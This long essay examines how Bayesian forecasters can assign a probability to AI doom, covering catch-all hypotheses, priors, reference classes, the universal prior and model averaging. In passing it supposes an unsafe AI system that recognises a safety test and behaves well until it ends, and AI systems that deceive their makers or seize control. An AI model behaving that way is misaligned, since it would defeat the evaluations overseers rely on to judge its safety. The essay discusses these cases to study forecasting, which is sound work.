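Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it improbable. Someone who gives a credence of 0.001 to a new kind of weapon can raise it when evidence appears, but someone who has never thought of that weapon has no credence to raise, because Bayes' theorem only moves credence between hypotheses already in the hypothesis space. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson, quoted by Zender, wrote that people had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws of physics, but the laws known then did not include relativity or quantum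 mechanics.

People can also know that their lists are incomplete, which Greaves and MacAskill call "conscious unawareness". Such a forecaster knows there may be dangers, and ways of escaping them, that she hasn't thought of and cannot describe. She might try to account for them all under a single heading.

### The catch-all hypothesis

A catch-all hypothesis covers possibilities nobody has thought of. It is the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true, and including it makes the hypothesis space complete because the truth must be either on the list or off it. Many risk estimates similarly leave room for unknown errors. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most of the existential risk that Ord assigns to climate change comes from the chance that current models are wrong.

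It is easier to give the catch-all hypothesis a prior than to update it. To set the prior, a forecaster might ask how often scientists in similar situations have later found that the right theory was missing from their list. But to update on new evidence with Bayes' theorem, she needs the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't predict anything in particular. Its likelihood is a weighted average over theories that nobody has formulated or assigned probabilities to.

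Suppose a forecaster has two theories about how training shapes an AI system's goals. Theory A says that training usually produces goals that include human survival, and theory B says that it usually produces goals indifferent to it. She gives A a prior of 0.5, B a prior of 0.4 and the catch-all 0.1. Then an experiment produces a surprising result, which had a probability of 0.1 if A is true and 0.05 if B is true. The catch-all's likelihood is undefined, so call it x. Its posterior is

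P(catch-all | result) = 0.1 × x ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × x) = 0.1x ÷ (0.07 + 0.1x)

The table shows the posteriors for three values of x.

| Value of x | Theory A | Theory B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 13% | 56% |

The same result can make the catch-all almost negligible or more probable than A and B together, and the forecaster's theories don't determine which. But whatever value x has, A is now 2.5 times as probable as B, up from 1.25 times. She can therefore still use Bayesian reasoning to compare the theories she has, even when she cannot use it to work out how probable either of them is.

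A result that is improbable under every listed theory is also a sign that the list may be too short. In 1981 doctors reported that five young men in Los Angeles had a rare pneumonia that usually struck only people with badly weakened immune systems. No familiar diagnosis explained the cases well. The men had AIDS, which nobody had yet described, so the correct explanation was in the catch-all. But the doctors could not have calculated the probability that an undescribed disease was responsible, since they had no idea how often such a disease would cause that pneumonia.

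In theory, a universal prior would leave much less to a catch-all, because it aims to include every computable hypothesis. But people work with short lists of hypotheses, so they also need to know what to do when someone adds a new one.

### Adding a new possibility

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she keeps the ratios between her old credences and scales them down to make room. Suppose she gave 0.6 to one possibility and 0.4 to another, and now wants to give 0.2 to a third. The old ones share the remaining 0.8:

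0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

A forecaster might give two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then think of a third and give it 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, she scales the first two down to 0.48 and 0.32, so the first is still one and a half times as probable as the second. The rule gets its name because ordinary Bayesian learning can reverse the change. If she later rules out the new possibility, she divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 and returns to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is attractive because thinking of a third possibility often gives her no evidence about which of the first two is more likely. But the rule doesn't determine how she should choose the 0.2.

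Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) used the catch-all to develop what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of giving it a single likelihood. When someone formulates a new theory, they split the old catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all. The ratios between the old theories' probabilities stay the same, and the new theory can gain support from evidence people already had.

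Suppose someone now thinks of theory C, and the forecaster gives it a prior of 0.06, taken from the catch-all's 0.1. She calculates that the surprising result had a probability of 0.5 if C is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for C. If one of these three theories is right, their probabilities are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. These figures remain conditional because the catch-all still has a prior of 0.04 and no definite likelihood. Many published probabilities may depend on a similar unstated condition, that the truth is among the possibilities the forecaster considered.

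The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that keeping the old ratios is not always rational. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered. Friends would have a good reason to plan a party in secret, so he should now think friendship is more likely, relative to an affair, than he did before. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio between the two probabilities the same.

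The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It then passes a test that safe systems pass 90 per cent of the time and, as far as she knows, unsafe ones pass 60 per cent of the time. Her credence that it is safe rises to 0.6. Then a colleague points out that an unsafe system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If she decides that unsafe systems would also pass 90 per cent of the time, passing is no longer evidence either way, and her credence should go back to 0.5 even though she has run no new test.

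A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that the forecaster should first keep the ratio and then correct her likelihoods. This gives the right answer, but only because she decides for herself when the second step is necessary. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for changing credences as little as possible when awareness grows, because the line between old and new beliefs is not clear enough.

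They think a person can still learn which situations tend to bring surprises, such as moving to a foreign country, and expect more surprises there. This is a reason for a forecaster to give the catch-all more weight in a new field of science than in a familiar card game. The catch-all should also get much more weight after a Singularity than before, since machines would be making discoveries quickly and few of the forecaster's past surprises would resemble the new ones.

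### Unknown routes to a known outcome

A person can give an outcome a credence without knowing every way it could happen. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of ages at death in Breslau to estimate people's chances of surviving to each age. Nobody then knew what caused most of the diseases that killed them. His estimates still covered those diseases because he based them on ages at death, not on a list of causes. Similarly, a spectator can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without knowing how he might do it.

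Human extinction is an outcome of this kind. By 2100 either everyone will be dead or someone will be alive, however many dangers are missing from the forecaster's list. But she has no record of earlier Singularities that could do for her what the death records did for Halley. Her credence must depend on the routes she knows about, on general considerations such as an agent's goals and abilities, and on some allowance for everything else:

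P(D | S) = P(D | listed, S) × P(listed | S) + P(D | unlisted, S) × P(unlisted | S)

As before, D is doom and S is a Singularity this century. "Listed" means that one of her theories is true, and "unlisted" is the catch-all. Suppose doom after a Singularity has probability 0.05 if theory A is true and 0.7 if theory B is. Before the experiment, A contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and B contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The catch-all could contribute anything from 0 to 0.1, so P(D | S) is between 0.305 and 0.405. With a 0.3 probability of a Singularity and a 0.02 chance of doom without one, her P(doom) is between about 0.11 and 0.14. Her ignorance of the unlisted theories has little effect on this estimate because she gives them a probability of only 0.1.

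After the surprising result, her P(doom) depends on how probable that result was under the catch-all. If the probability was 0.01, her P(doom) falls to between 0.08 and 0.09. If it was 0.9, the range is 0.04 to 0.21, and if she refuses to choose a likelihood, the range is 0.04 to 0.22. The experiment has left her with a wider range than she started with, because it may have shown that neither of her theories is right. More evidence doesn't always bring a forecaster closer to a single number, but it is still worth collecting, since a narrow range based on two wrong theories would have misled her.

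Forecasters also find it harder to give a credence to wider definitions of doom, such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, than to extinction, even if they know equally little about what would cause either. A doctor could in principle check whether any humans were alive in 2100, but whether humanity had permanently lost its potential might depend on possibilities that nobody has yet thought of. People in 1900 could have understood what it meant for humans to survive the century. They would have found it much harder to judge whether a world with the internet and nuclear weapons fulfilled humanity's potential, because they lacked the necessary ideas.

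## Where a prior for an unknown regime can come from

A forecaster needs a prior even if she has no record of earlier Singularities and no complete list of what might follow one. The main Bayesian reply to the model-failure argument is that she can always form a prior, because it represents what she doesn't know as well as what she does. Knowing little about the world after a Singularity therefore affects which credence she should have, but it doesn't stop her from having one.

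The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the philosopher Patrick Maher's example of a coin with either two heads or two tails. One person might say the probability of heads is 1/2, because she has no evidence for either. Another might say it is either 0 or 1, but he doesn't know which. They don't disagree, because she is giving a credence, which depends on her evidence, and he is describing the coin. P(doom) is a credence, so not knowing the "real" chance of doom after a Singularity is no objection to it. A better objection is that no number is an obvious choice for doom the way 1/2 is for Maher's coin.

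### What the betting argument establishes

The best-known argument that credences should obey the rules of probability is about bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The argument treats a person's credence in a claim as the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. In the entry's simplest example, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, so she is willing to pay $1.02 for the two bets. Exactly one bet will pay $1, so she will lose two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss a Dutch book.

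Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, which is roughly that nobody whose prices obey the rules is open to one. The Dutch book argument therefore settles little about P(doom). A forecaster can give doom a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 and be safe from a Dutch book either way, as long as survival gets the remaining probability. Even for a die, infinitely many assignments of probability to the six faces obey the rules, and only one of them treats the die as fair.

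The argument also doesn't prove that she must have a single credence. She could refuse to bet, or she could offer to buy a bet on doom for 5 cents and to sell one for 70 cents, with no single price at which she would do both. Either way, no bookmaker could guarantee himself a profit from her.

Ramsey and de Finetti thought incoherent credences were a kind of inconsistency. Someone with such credences might, for example, value a guaranteed dollar at $1.02. The threat of losing money isn't the real problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because a bookmaker who took the other side of the same bets would give that person a sure gain. The inconsistency argument also works for human extinction, although nobody could collect on a bet on it.

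Coherence limits a forecaster's P(doom) to a range set by her credences in a Singularity and in doom without one, but it gives no reason to prefer any value within that range.

### Probabilities without a record

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) makes a more practical case in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People already call one-off events likely or unlikely, and he argues that percentages make these judgments clearer. For example, humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but percentages can show that reaching Andromeda is much less likely, since it would require overturning well-established physics.

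Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, might give a president a 17 per cent chance of impeachment. Alexander lists several reasons why 17 is a better answer than 38. Events the team gives a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, other skilled forecasters arrive at similar numbers, and an oil trader who relied on the figure would make more money than one who chose a number at random. If someone objects to calling this number a probability, Alexander suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it in exactly the same way.

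This is a good answer to anyone who thinks one-off events can't have probabilities. But people trust the 17 per cent because of the team's track record, and no such record supports Alexander's own 20 per cent estimate that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

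Scott Alexander's most controversial claim is that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent. He compares a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unknown process whose two outcomes he has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". He argues that the probability of heads is 50 per cent in all three cases, because the number describes the balance between outcomes and not the amount of information behind it. In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), the hosts of the podcast *Increments* replied to all five of his arguments and objected to the 50 per cent figure.

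In the third case, the secret labelling does all the work. Let p be the probability of one outcome of the unknown process. Since that outcome is equally likely to have either label,

P(heads) = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p) = 1/2

whatever p is. The answer would be 1/2 even for someone who knew that p was 0.01. Nobody has secretly swapped the labels on "doom" and "no doom", so the example gives no reason to put doom at 50 per cent.

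Alexander uses the 50 per cent figure for AI to argue that people who find it absurd must know something, for instance that most technologies don't destroy the world. He doesn't recommend the figure. He also says, rightly, that a probability is the output of reasoning, not a substitute for it, so the number is only as good as the reasoning. Bayesians disagree about how far reasoning can settle a prior, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists as the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes want people with the same information to start from the same prior, so they need a method for finding it.

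### Treating outcomes as equally likely

The oldest method is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, provided all cases are equally possible. The probability that a die shows more than four is therefore 2/6.

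But the answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the cases. Here are four ways to apply the principle to human extinction after a Singularity, using today's population of about 8.2 billion.

| Cases treated as equally likely | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; no extinction | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival without control of the future; survival with control | 1/3 |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 8.2 billion | about 1 in 8.2 billion |
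| Life or death for each person separately | practically 0 |

In the last case, about half of humanity would survive, and the chance that everyone dies would be the same as the chance of 8.2 billion coins all landing tails. A forecaster could also raise the probability of extinction to 9/10 by listing nine ways for machines to kill everyone and one way for people to survive, and counting each as equally likely.

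The principle of indifference works for a die because the six faces are physically alike, so renumbering them changes nothing. The outcomes of a Singularity have no such symmetry. Knowing nothing about what follows a Singularity gives us no reason to divide the future into exactly two parts, so it doesn't justify the fifty-fifty odds that people sometimes give humanity. The principle therefore puts no limit on P(D | S), the probability of doom given a Singularity, because the value it produces depends on which categories we choose.

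### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace had another method for cases where there is a record to count. If an event has happened in s out of n trials, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial:

P(next) = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from exchangeability and a uniform prior, which makes every value of the constant probability θ equally likely at first. A draft post, *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, works through the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads three times in three tosses. The probability of three heads is θ³, so high values of θ gain credence and low values lose it. The average of θ is then 4/5, which matches the rule for three successes in three trials.

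Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. The rule is for someone who knows only the count, and Laplace immediately added that anyone who understood what causes day and night would give far higher odds.

For extinction, each year that humanity survives is a trial without doom. After n such years, the rule implies that

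P(doom within the next m years) = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The table shows the results at the end of 2026, when 74 years remain until the end of 2100.

| Counting starts with | Years survived | Doom in the next year | Doom by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first modern humans | 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| Industry (1800) | 226 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | 81 | 1.2% | 47% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 4 | 17% | 94% |

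The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the answers range from almost impossible to almost certain. The count should start when the present process began, but that is what the forecaster needed help deciding. If a Singularity starts a new process, the count restarts there with no trials, and the rule gives a 1/2 chance of doom in the first period, whether that period is a year or a century. The chance of doom within the first hundred years is then 99 per cent if the forecaster counts in years and 50 per cent if the forecaster counts in centuries.

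Other priors don't remove the problem. Statisticians often use the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same results whether they express the unknown quantity as a probability or, say, as odds. It puts more weight than a uniform prior on values of θ near 0 and 1. For the coin, it raises the chance of a fourth head from 80 to 87.5 per cent, but with no trials it still gives 1/2.

Laplace's rule is most useful when the trials are clearly comparable. A forecaster estimating the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, has good reason to count all 300,000 years of human existence, and the resulting estimate is low. But her count could never have included an extinction, because nobody would have been left to record it.

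### Choosing a reference class

Other species are a better source in that respect, because extinct ones left fossils. Palaeontologists estimate that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. However, most of those species never met an animal much more intelligent than themselves.

Species that have met humans may be a closer match for people who meet superhuman machines. Between 1 and 2 per cent of known mammal species have died out since 1500, most of them at least partly because of humans. All other human species, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. A forecaster who looked only at them would put the risk near 100 per cent, though nobody knows how much modern humans contributed to their extinction. Cattle and rats, by contrast, are far more numerous than they would be without people. Each of these classes resembles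 the human situation in some way, but the extinction records don't show which resemblance matters.

Priors based on past technologies vary just as much. Alexander notes that new technologies have not destroyed the world, which supports a low prior for AI, but he thinks AI is more dangerous than a typical invention. By Laplace's rule, 10,000 harmless inventions would give the next one about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world. Hanson's human record has only two changes of growth mode, farming and industry, and humanity survived both. If the forecaster counts only those, the rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that humanity will not survive the next one.

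The writer Freddie deBoer used time as the reference class. He assumed that humans have existed for 300,000 years, put a 100-year life at 0.33 per cent of that span, and called it a bad bet that those 100 years would include the most important period in history. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), Alexander corrected the figure to 0.033 per cent and argued that calendar time was the wrong measure.

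DeBoer's reasoning works for asteroids, which strike at random times, but inventions come from people and economies, so Alexander offers two other ways to count. About 7 per cent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today, so if great events are spread evenly over people, a given one has about a 7 per cent chance of falling within the present generation. If they are spread evenly over technological and economic progress, he estimates a 15 per cent chance for deBoer's lifetime so far. There have been two changes this large, farming and industry, so he doubles the 15 per cent to get a prior of about 30 per cent that another will happen in a lifetime.

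To check deBoer's method, Alexander points to 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. Alexander thinks this was probably the closest humanity has come to destroying itself in its 300,000 years, and it happened within deBoer's lifetime. One example can't show that 30 per cent is right, but it suggests that 0.033 per cent is the wrong kind of estimate. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* makes a similar mistake in arguing that any single decade has a very small chance of bringing superintelligence. That is true of a decade picked at random from the whole future, but a decade of heavy spending on AI research is not a random one.

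Alexander's 15 per cent also depends on how he measures progress. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so two-thirds of all economic progress, measured in absolute output, has happened since his birth. Alexander prefers to count proportional growth, so that a tripling counts the same whenever it happens, which lowers the share to about 20 per cent. He gets 15 per cent by using a measure of productivity. He has good reasons for this choice, but a forecaster who chose differently could get a prior several times as high.

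The 30 per cent is a prior for a Singularity, not for doom. For an apocalypse within a lifetime, Alexander suggests "maybe 7%" but says he isn't sure. He points out that 7 per cent measures how surprising it would be to belong to the last generation, and that the chance of an apocalypse now could be much lower if humanity has millions of years ahead of it. The reference classes therefore help with part of P(doom), because they make it hard to dismiss a Singularity this century as absurd and suggest that natural disasters add very little to the risk. Estimates of the chance of doom after a Singularity range from under 1 per cent to nearly 100.

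### The universal prior

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that needs no reference class and no list of outcomes. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and gave shorter programs more weight. A program that is L bits long gets

weight = 2^(−L)

so every extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next observation, a forecaster would take all the programs that have printed the correct sequence so far and add up the weights of those that agree on what comes next. This is a precise version of the idea that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

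The universal prior always gives some probability to a change of regime. Suppose one program prints observations according to rule A forever, and another follows rule A for a million steps and then switches to rule B. The second program has to include the date of the change and a description of rule B. If this takes 30 extra bits, its weight is 2^(−30) times that of the first, or about one billionth. Both programs print the same thing for the first million steps, so no evidence from that period can change the ratio of their weights. Many other programs switch at other dates or to other rules, and their combined weight is much greater than the weight of any one of them.

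In principle, then, a Bayesian can have a prior over regimes that nobody has experienced or imagined, as long as some program could generate them. This is the strongest reply to the claim that probability can't be applied to what follows a Singularity. But the prior doesn't provide a usable number, because program length depends on the programming language. In a language with a short built-in command for switching to rule B, the change might take 10 extra bits instead of 30. Its relative weight would then be about one in a thousand, a million times higher than before.

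Defenders of the universal prior can cite a theorem that changing the programming language changes the weights it assigns by at most a fixed factor, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it first loads a translator. With enough data, that factor stops mattering. But a translator of only 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30, and no data from after a Singularity exist yet.

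Even if everyone agreed on a programming language, nobody could calculate the prior. That would require knowing which programs run forever without printing anything more, and by Turing's result on the halting problem, no algorithm can always determine this. In practice, people borrow Solomonoff's preference for simplicity and apply it by judgement. This helps them reject theories with many arbitrary parts, but it helps much less in deciding whether it is simpler for a machine to have its makers' goals or different ones.

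### Averaging over rival models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each one a credence and average their answers. The average follows from the rules of probability, so it needs no extra assumption. *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* describes Harriet, a forecaster who is undecided between three simplified views of AI.

| Model | Harriet's credence | Chance of doom | Contribution |
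|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement is inevitable and deadly | 5% | about 100% | 5 points |
| Progress is slow enough to allow warnings | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| AI is mostly hype | 25% | 1 in a trillion | almost none |

Her P(doom) is 5.7 per cent. Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from a model she thinks is probably false, so her answer mainly reflects how much credence she gives that model. Keeping the models separate is still useful. News that laboratories are careless with dangerous viruses, for example, might change the chance of doom in the second model without affecting the other two.

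In the post's main example, a journalist asks a cosmologist for the probability that the universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. He says he doesn't know but, when pressed, puts the chance somewhere between 10^(−100) and 1, with a credence of 1 per cent for each power of ten in that range. His median estimate is 10^(−50). The journalist takes the average and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

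Her arithmetic is correct. About 90 per cent of the average comes from the top band, where the chance of shutdown is between 10 and 100 per cent. The author objects that this method gives too much probability to dangers that nobody can disprove. Good evidence puts the chance of an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs at roughly one in a million per century, while the method gives a danger with no evidence behind it a chance thousands of times higher.

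One reader replied that the fault lies in the cosmologist's prior, not in the averaging. If x is the smallest chance he allows, his average is

average = 1 ÷ ln(1/x)

With a lower limit of 10^(−10), he would have predicted a 1 in 23 chance, and with 10^(−1000), 1 in 2,300. He chose 10^(−100) only because it sounded ridiculously small. The reader is right, and the same point applies to doom after a Singularity. Spreading credence evenly over powers of ten is another way of dividing up the cases, however humble it looks, and the answer depends on the lower limit. The cosmologist would have done better to start from the fact that most strange claims about the universe are false, and then ask how much the argument for this one should change his credence.

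*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) draws a different lesson, that "means are misleading". Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that together lead to catastrophe once somebody has built human-level AI, such as whether it would be hard to make the systems safe and whether they could gain enough power to take control. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates instead picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The headline result was 1.6 per cent, and about half of the simulations gave a risk below 3 per cent.

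Many of the results are low because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent give about 1.3 per cent, and a final step at 100 per cent doesn't raise the total. Bates concludes that humanity more likely than not lives in a low-risk world, with a smaller chance that it lives in a very dangerous one. About 5 per cent of the simulations put the risk at 50 per cent or more.

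But the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent comes mostly from Bates summarising the simulations with a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low estimates much more weight than a simple average does. Drawing answers at random can't by itself lower the simple average, because when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates puts the simple average of such a distribution at perhaps 15 per cent.

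Suppose someone thinks she is equally likely to live in a world with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe or one with a 50 per cent risk. In 100 such situations she should expect 25 or 26 catastrophes, because half of the worlds would have a 50 per cent risk, so her credence should be 25.5 per cent. The geometric mean of the odds gives a P(doom) of about 9 per cent, which would be incoherent with her other beliefs. The geometric mean may be a sensible way to combine forecasts from different people, who might share much of the same information, but it is the wrong way for one person to average over her own uncertainty.

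Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are related. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10 per cent chance, and a pessimist gives each 90 per cent. The chance of both steps happening is then 1 per cent for the optimist and 81 per cent for the pessimist, an average of 41 per cent. Mixing their answers at random adds combinations that pair one person's answer with the other's, and the average falls to 25 per cent. Those combinations describe worlds that nobody believes in if a person who expects one step to go badly has reasons to expect the same of the next.

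Bates is right that a single average hides how risk is spread across possible worlds. A 15 per cent risk could mean a 15 per cent risk in every world, or safety in most and disaster in a few. In the second case, finding out which world we are in would be very valuable. But the average is still the right credence for now, as Maher's coin illustrates. The coin is certain to land one way, but someone who doesn't know which should bet at even odds.

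Averaging also limits what a forecaster can coherently believe. If Harriet accepts that doom is almost certain under the first model and gives that model at least 5 per cent credence, her P(doom) can't be below 5 per cent, however safe AI is under the other models. The 25 per cent she gives to the third model likewise keeps her P(doom) below about 75 per cent. If she is unsure of the first weight and would accept anything from 1 to 10 per cent, with the second model taking up the difference, her P(doom) runs from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent. That range is narrow enough to be informative, but only because she has reasons to think runaway self-improvement is unlikely. Someone with no view on that question could give the first model any weight from 0 to 1, so her P(doom) could be almost anything.

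## Whether evidence gathered beforehand can correct the prior

Evidence might settle how much weight Harriet's first model deserves. Bayesians usually expect people with different priors to move closer to agreement as they share evidence, as the two doctors did after five positive tests. For doom after a Singularity, the evidence would have to bring people closer to agreement before the Singularity happens, because afterwards it may be too late to be useful.

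### How shared evidence brings people together

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data, as Parmigiani (2012) summarised it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*.

Agreement can take a long time. An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, simulates two people who watch the same coin. Before the first toss, a sceptic puts the chance of heads at 0.11 and an optimist puts it at 0.89. The coin actually lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses, both put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 0.64. The lecture also uses a stricter measure of disagreement, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event at all:

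d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

This gap falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses, so the two people still differ by 23 percentage points on some question, such as whether the coin will land heads more than about 64 per cent of the time in the long run. The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one percentage point would take about 340,000 tosses.

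The theorem has conditions. Both people must see the same evidence, and that evidence must eventually settle every question they disagree about. For both of them to be sure of reaching agreement, neither may give a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. The size of their disagreement doesn't matter otherwise. Credences of 0.01 and 0.99 are no obstacle, but credences of 0 and 0.000001 are, as Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out. (This Nielsen is a philosopher, not the physicist who split the arrival of a Singularity into three events.)

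Nielsen and Stewart also worked out what happens when the last condition partly fails. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while her friend gives a 0.7 chance that it is fair and a 0.3 chance that it has two heads. If the coin is fair, it will eventually land tails, and from then on they agree completely. If it has two heads, the friend becomes almost certain that it will never land tails, while the first person still gives tails a 1/2 chance on the next toss, even after a thousand heads in a row. Nielsen and Stewart prove that, as shared evidence accumulates, the largest gap between their probabilities goes either to 0 or to 1. The friend should therefore give a 0.7 chance to agreement and a 0.3 chance to complete disagreement.

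Someone who gives a Singularity zero probability is in the same position as the person who is certain that the coin is fair. Few people who publish a P(doom) are that dogmatic. For them, the problem is the condition about evidence, because no observation made before a Singularity settles whether doom will follow. The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how far apart two forecasts will be when the Singularity starts.

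### Rival theories that predict the same present

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence gathered beforehand may not bring estimates based on different priors any closer together. No journal has reviewed the essay, and it includes a request for help with an unproved conjecture, so the mathematics needs checking.

The author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give nearly the same value, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical because astronomers keep collecting observations that bear directly on it. According to the author, P(doom) is not canonical, because the available theories of AI predict the same events right up to the catastrophe.

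The essay illustrates this with a dispute between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building advanced AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about people who welcome an approaching asteroid because it might make them immortal. The author treats each analogy as a language in which some futures are simple to describe and others are complicated, so the choice of analogy affects the prior, just as the choice of language affects the universal prior.

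A small example shows how much depends on the evidence. Suppose there are two theories, a high-risk one on which doom has probability 0.8 and a low-risk one on which it has probability 0.05. Anna gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the high-risk theory, and Ben gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. For each of them,

P(doom) = 0.8 × P(high-risk theory) + 0.05 × P(low-risk theory)

They then see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio.

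| Evidence for the high-risk theory | Combined ratio | Anna's P(doom) | Ben's P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.725 | 0.125 |
| Ten observations with a ratio of 1.05 | 1.63 | 0.752 | 0.165 |
| Five observations with a ratio of 3 | 243 | 0.800 | 0.773 |

The ten weak observations hardly affect the disagreement, while the five strong ones almost end it. Weak evidence could have the same effect if enough of it accumulated, since 113 independent observations with a ratio of 1.05 together provide slightly more evidence than the five strong ones. The author makes the bolder claim that the combined ratio stays close to 1 however many years pass. In that case, the evidence leaves P(doom) anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8, and Anna's and Ben's estimates mainly reflect their priors.

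This is partial identification again, which the econometrician Charles Manski developed for problems that more data of the same kind can't solve. Suppose a pollster gets answers from 80 per cent of the people she asks, and half of those say yes. Then between 40 and 60 per cent of everyone she asked would say yes, depending on how the people who didn't answer would have responded. If she asks ten times as many people and a fifth of them still don't answer, the range is just as wide.

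The essay's main theorem is sound. If the combined likelihood ratio stays near 1, two people who start far apart stay far apart, which follows almost immediately from Bayes' theorem. But the author assumes without proof that AI is a case of this kind. The author also assumes that the rival languages differ enough to reverse which futures count as simple, but hasn't written the theories out in both languages and compared their lengths, which is needed to show this. The only general result on the point puts an upper limit on how far the languages can differ, so it can't show that they differ a lot.

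A year without catastrophe can be evidence. The author writes that another such year fits both kinds of theory equally well, but that depends on when a theory predicts doom. If a theory implied a 1 per cent chance of doom each year, a quiet year would barely count against it. If it implied a 20 per cent chance in each of the past four years, the chance of surviving all four was 0.8^4, or 0.41, and survival should cut the odds on that theory by more than half. The author's claim is most plausible for theories that place the danger entirely after a Singularity, since they predict no catastrophe until then.

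### The aliens and the meteor

A reader of the essay objected with a story about aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit. They see a meteor the size of the Moon heading for them, and they know enough physics and geology to forecast what will happen. The reader thinks AI is similar. People know a great deal about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and when they argue about doom, they argue from models of these things and criticise one another's models. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and count how many survived.

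The author replied that the aliens face a new event but a familiar mechanism. They have tested their physics on falling rocks and planetary orbits, so they only need to work out the consequences. With AI, the mechanism is in dispute. If one theory predicts that AI systems will deceive their makers and another predicts that institutions will keep them safe, and both fit everything seen so far equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Unlimited computing power would not help, because it doesn't create data that favour one theory over the other.

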